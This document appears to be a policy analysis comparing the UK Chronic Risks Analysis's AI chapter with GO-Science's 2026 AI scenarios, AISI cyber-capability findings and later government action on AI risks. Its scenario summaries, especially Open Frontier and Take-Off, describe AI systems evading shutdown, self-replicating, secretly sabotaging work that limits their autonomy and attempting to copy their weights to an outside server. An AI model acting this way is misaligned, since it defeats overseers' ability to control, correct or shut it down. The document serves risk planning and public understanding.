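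Open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon gain such abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the most capable open-weight model it tested for cyber tasks, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. This supports the CRA's warning that open models could help less sophisticated attackers, especially since people need less skill to use a model that works alone.

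The CRA's wording fits the newer evidence less well. Its AI diagram predicts "increasingly sophisticated" attacks, whereas NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) stresses speed, scale and efficiency and expects attackers' goals to stay much the same. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Horne made a similar point in November 2026. Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He was concerned that attackers can find and exploit old, neglected weaknesses on a far larger scale. For the imaginary laboratory, that makes retiring old machines more urgent than preparing for new kinds of attack.

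The effect on actual harm is less clear, as Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered weaknesses. Defenders benefit from the same tools, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. However, a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and the skills shortage makes that harder.

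The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports that the warning includes ransomware, so the CRA's example is now close to an official forecast. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed in December and says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

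None of these findings applies to biological weapons. A tester can let a model attack a simulated network and count the steps it completes, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon from start to finish. That leaves the CRA's own evidence. Five chapters mention AI helping to create pathogens or biological weapons, but the evidence is older and thinner than this repetition suggests. The terrorism chapter cites two government papers from 2023, and the engineering biology chapter cites a 2021 Ministry of Defence paper on human augmentation. The chapters are also inconsistent about timing. One describes the misuse of AI and engineering biology together as a short-term trajectory, while another attributes more dangerous pathogens to "future AI".

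The general concern is still reasonable. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), published on the same day as the CRA, includes a foreword in which the minister describes advances such as engineering biology as both a source of better treatments and an opportunity for hostile groups and states. But attackers would still have to turn a design into a weapon, and according to the terrorism chapter, they used blades or blunt force in almost 80% of UK terrorist attacks since 2018. Some safeguards, such as the government's guidance on screening orders for synthetic genetic material, also work whether or not AI produced the design. The CRA lists this guidance under engineering biology but not in the AI chapter.

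## How does it compare with other UK government foresight on AI?

GO-Science, which produced the CRA with the Cabinet Office, has also written three works about AI alone. The oldest is *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025), a 2023 discussion paper whose current web version dates from April 2025. The CRA's AI chapter cites it only for examples of what AI can do. In 2023 GO-Science made its first full set of scenarios for AI in 2030, which it published in April 2025, a few months before the CRA. On 15 June 2026 it published an updated set, made with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

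| Work | Purpose | Time horizon | Method | Most severe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI paper, 2023 | Summarise evidence on AI's capabilities and risks for policymakers | 2030 | Desk research and over 50 experts, April to September 2023 | An existential threat, which many experts think highly unlikely |
| First AI scenarios, made in 2023 | Test policies against different futures | 2030 | Workshops with over 70 experts, then a structured check of which outcomes can coexist | AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend, in two of five scenarios |
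| CRA, July 2025 | Help risk professionals to plan | Undated | Literature, existing scenarios and workshops | An arms race, and AI-designed biological weapons |
| Updated AI scenarios, June 2026 | Give all departments a shared baseline | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | As in 2023, with new evidence and peer review | "Potentially even existential harms" |

Neither the CRA nor GO-Science's 2026 scenarios give probabilities, so a reader can't judge from them how worried to be. The CRA's AI chapter explains less than the scenarios do. It has four short statements about the future, whereas each scenario runs to several pages and gives a chain of causes with dates, so a reader can see what would have to happen first and watch for it.

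### Did the first AI scenarios feed into the CRA?

The Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) doesn't name the government scenarios it reuses, but the Government Office for Science (GO-Science)'s own AI scenarios were the obvious choice. GO-Science says departments used its first set of AI scenarios widely, but it doesn't mention the CRA.

The content of the two works offers some weak evidence. To make the first scenarios, GO-Science picked five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative: "AI Disappoints", "AI Wild West", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge".

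Of these scenarios, "AI Wild West" resembles the AI chapter's statement about open-source models, and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" resembles its statement about jobs. Both worries were common in 2023, however, and the team could have found them in many places. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge" both covered misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend, and neither has a counterpart in the chapter. The team either used the scenarios and dropped this theme, or overlooked work by one of its own two parent offices.

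### Six uncertainties and three trajectories

The 2026 scenarios use six uncertainties, because GO-Science separated job losses from adoption. It scores each from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 marking the most extreme outcomes it considers plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than today's.

It then sorts the scenarios by how fast AI improves. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues at its current rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at almost all of them.

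| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score indicates a good outcome for security and cooperation but a bad one for jobs. The scores are also rough. GO-Science gives access in Slow Burn a 3 in the scenario and a 2 in an annex.

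The pace implied by continued progress depends on which trend one projects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) reports that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere in the same report, GO-Science gives a doubling time of about seven months across many domains.

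In the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that would take a person a month (about 170 working hours) or longer. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach tasks of that length in early 2027 at the faster rate and in 2028 at the slower one. Both dates are well before 2030, so the middle trajectory may be too cautious on this point. GO-Science warns that the METR data covers structured work such as software, and says it didn't base the trajectories on any single benchmark.

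### Four futures short of take-off

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data are in short supply and current designs reach their limits. A market correction the same year slows growth, and public opposition and legal worries hold back adoption. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, sometimes delete emails or documents, but the damage is limited. AI still writes nearly all code in this scenario.

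Open Frontier has the same capability score and much worse security. Conflict disrupts chip supplies, businesses turn to cheaper open models, and Chinese systems become the standard in most regions outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and states use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, run many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. GO-Science therefore treats loss of control as possible without superhuman AI.

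The next two scenarios have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. In Augmented Growth, social, legal and practical constraints keep people involved in most tasks. Many jobs disappear, but new ones appear, unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s. Allied countries agree on safety standards, although nobody can be sure that everyone complies.

In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold most of the market, and most firms automate many of the roles people can do remotely. Only half the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and weaker consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

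The CRA covers unemployment and new opportunities in a single statement about jobs. The 2026 scenarios separate them and give reasons for each. This is more useful to planners, who can check which conditions are appearing. Transformation Economy also adds a step missing from the AI chapter's argument about tax. In that scenario, income tax receipts fall and welfare costs rise, while much of the profit from AI goes overseas, where the UK can't easily tax it.

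### Take-Off

Take-Off begins with AI that automates AI research, so each generation helps build a better one faster. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and compress decades of scientific progress into years. The leading US companies have merged into a partnership with their government, which controls access. The UK and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind.

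During training, the leading system developed goals of resisting control and gaining influence without its operators noticing. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each fix appears to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check. Officials dismiss the concerns because they fear losing the race, and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

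The economy makes this worse. Growth returns to post-war boom levels, but unemployment rises above recession levels and asset owners take most of the gains. People still sign off major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the system more room to pursue its own goals. International tension resembles that of the Cold War, and the UK has lost much of its influence.

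GO-Science describes no catastrophe by 2030, but in its outlook for 2040, AI systems could use cyber attacks or scientific knowledge to keep or extend their power. In the most extreme case, this could threaten human existence. Criminals or terrorists who obtained such systems could also do critical harm, even if the systems were not misaligned.

GO-Science left UK government action out of all five scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. Its warning of existential harm "without government intervention" therefore partly restates an assumption. It also offers no scenario in which the most capable AI is safe, so a department that wants to plan for a successful take-off would have to write its own.

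Departments use the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for health and care, and assumed AI would be highly capable. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each to more extreme conditions.

### What do the CRA's four statements leave out?

The six uncertainties provide a checklist for the AI chapter's statements about the future.

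| Uncertainty | What the CRA's statements cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Nothing | How good AI may become, and whether it will speed up its own development |
| Access | Easier access to open-source models | Who will control the best models, and at what price |
| Security | Attackers with little skill; disinformation | Misalignment, loss of human control, and reasoning that people cannot check |
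| Adoption | Mistrust of institutions | How much autonomy people will give to AI |
| Job losses | Displacement, new roles and deskilling | What would tip the balance between them |
| Cooperation | An arms race that hinders agreement | Conflict over chips, and dependence on foreign AI |

The chapter covers some of these elsewhere, such as the power of large technology companies, which it describes as a present problem. The gap on capability matters most because the answers to several of the others depend on how capable AI is. For example, a reader can't tell whether the statement about jobs assumes AI that drafts emails or AI that runs whole projects.

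The main omission is in the security row. GO-Science divides security into alignment, control, interpretability and malicious use, and the CRA's statements cover only malicious use. Outside the AI chapter, the chapters on security, technology and state threats describe people misusing AI, but none of them discusses AI that acts against its operators' intentions. The skills chapter and the closing analysis don't discuss it either, and none of the links to AI in the other chapters' diagrams involves it.

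The UK Government's frontier AI paper named three things that AI would need to do to pose an existential threat: outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The AI chapter comes closest to this in its definition, which lists "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges of rapid progress. This is something like the first condition, but the chapter leaves out the other two, so it doesn't explain what might follow if safety measures fell behind.

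### Is there a good case for the narrower scope?

A defender of the CRA could argue that a four-page chapter for emergency planners, charities and businesses should perhaps concentrate on fraud, cyber attacks and jobs. Those readers will meet these issues sooner, and few of them can influence how a company in California trains its models. The state of the technology in 2023 also supports this view. The frontier AI paper described early agents such as AutoGPT as often getting stuck in a loop. Some of the experts GO-Science consulted did not think human-level AI was possible, while others expected it as early as 2025. The paper also noted that many people who predicted it soon had a commercial interest in saying so.

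These are good reasons to leave out something like Take-Off, but they don't justify leaving out loss of control altogether. The CRA has a heading for longer-term uncertainties, which suits a danger that experts dispute and cannot rule out. It also includes plenty that a charity can't influence, such as vetoes in the UN Security Council. A business that uses AI agents can do something about control, because it decides which accounts and systems the agents may access.

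Another defence is that a sudden loss of control falls outside the definition of a chronic risk. If an AI system escaped human control and shut down a power grid, that would be an acute event and would belong in the National Risk Register. But the minister asked about adding it there replied that AI was a chronic risk, so the scenario could be missing from both documents. The Government Office for Science also describes people losing control gradually as they hand more decisions to AI. That would erode a way of life over time, which is almost exactly how the CRA defines a chronic risk.

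The better defence of the omission is that another part of government was already tracking loss-of-control risks. In the same February 2026 reply on Parallel Parliament, the minister said that DSIT keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios. The omission therefore doesn't show that the government had ignored the danger, but the CRA's readers got a narrower account than officials had, and the AI chapter doesn't mention the DSIT register.

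Some commentators outside government have accepted the CRA's framing. BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* lists AI with cyber threats, digital platforms and dominant technology companies as "long-term, systemic challenges" for digital resilience. BAE Systems sells cyber security services, so it has an interest in this emphasis, and its comment is more about the technology theme as a whole than about AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's complaint that the 2023 register left AI out of the acute risks is more relevant to the gap. One of the think tank's researchers, Hamish Hobbs, later advised on or reviewed the 2026 scenarios as an outside expert.

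### How official treatment changed in 2026

In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress", according to Parallel Parliament. The CRA's AI chapter describes rapid progress as a challenge but doesn't explore where it might lead.

The government published a new National Risk Register on 14 July 2026, with seven new risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) names five of them: interference in the democratic process, digital resilience failure, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems. None of the five is a failure of AI itself, but the document presents the three cyber risks in the context of a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI.

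This matches the division of labour between the register and the CRA. It also helps planners prepare, since a water company can rehearse an attack on its own systems whether or not the attacker used AI. But the approach works only where AI helps a human attacker. When an AI system causes the harm by itself, planners may have no existing entry to attach it to.

Ministers took up that kind of harm on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out several pieces of work:

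- The government will explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks. These risks explicitly include loss of control.
- The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually face.
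- The government will look at how organisations can identify and report near misses, so that others learn from them quickly.

The government also plans to extend two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Narayan, by then AI Minister, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

Most of this is still exploratory. The government has yet to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services, and the October announcement creates no new reporting duty. No evidence shows that the CRA led to the announcement, and it is an unlikely source because its AI chapter omits loss of control. The 2026 scenarios are a more plausible influence because AISI helped to make them and to issue the announcement, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

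Near-miss reporting would address one weakness in Take-Off, where each warning sign looks like an isolated fault. If operators had to report such faults to one body, somebody might notice a pattern. Reporting would help less with a system that hides its behaviour well, because operators can report only what they detect.
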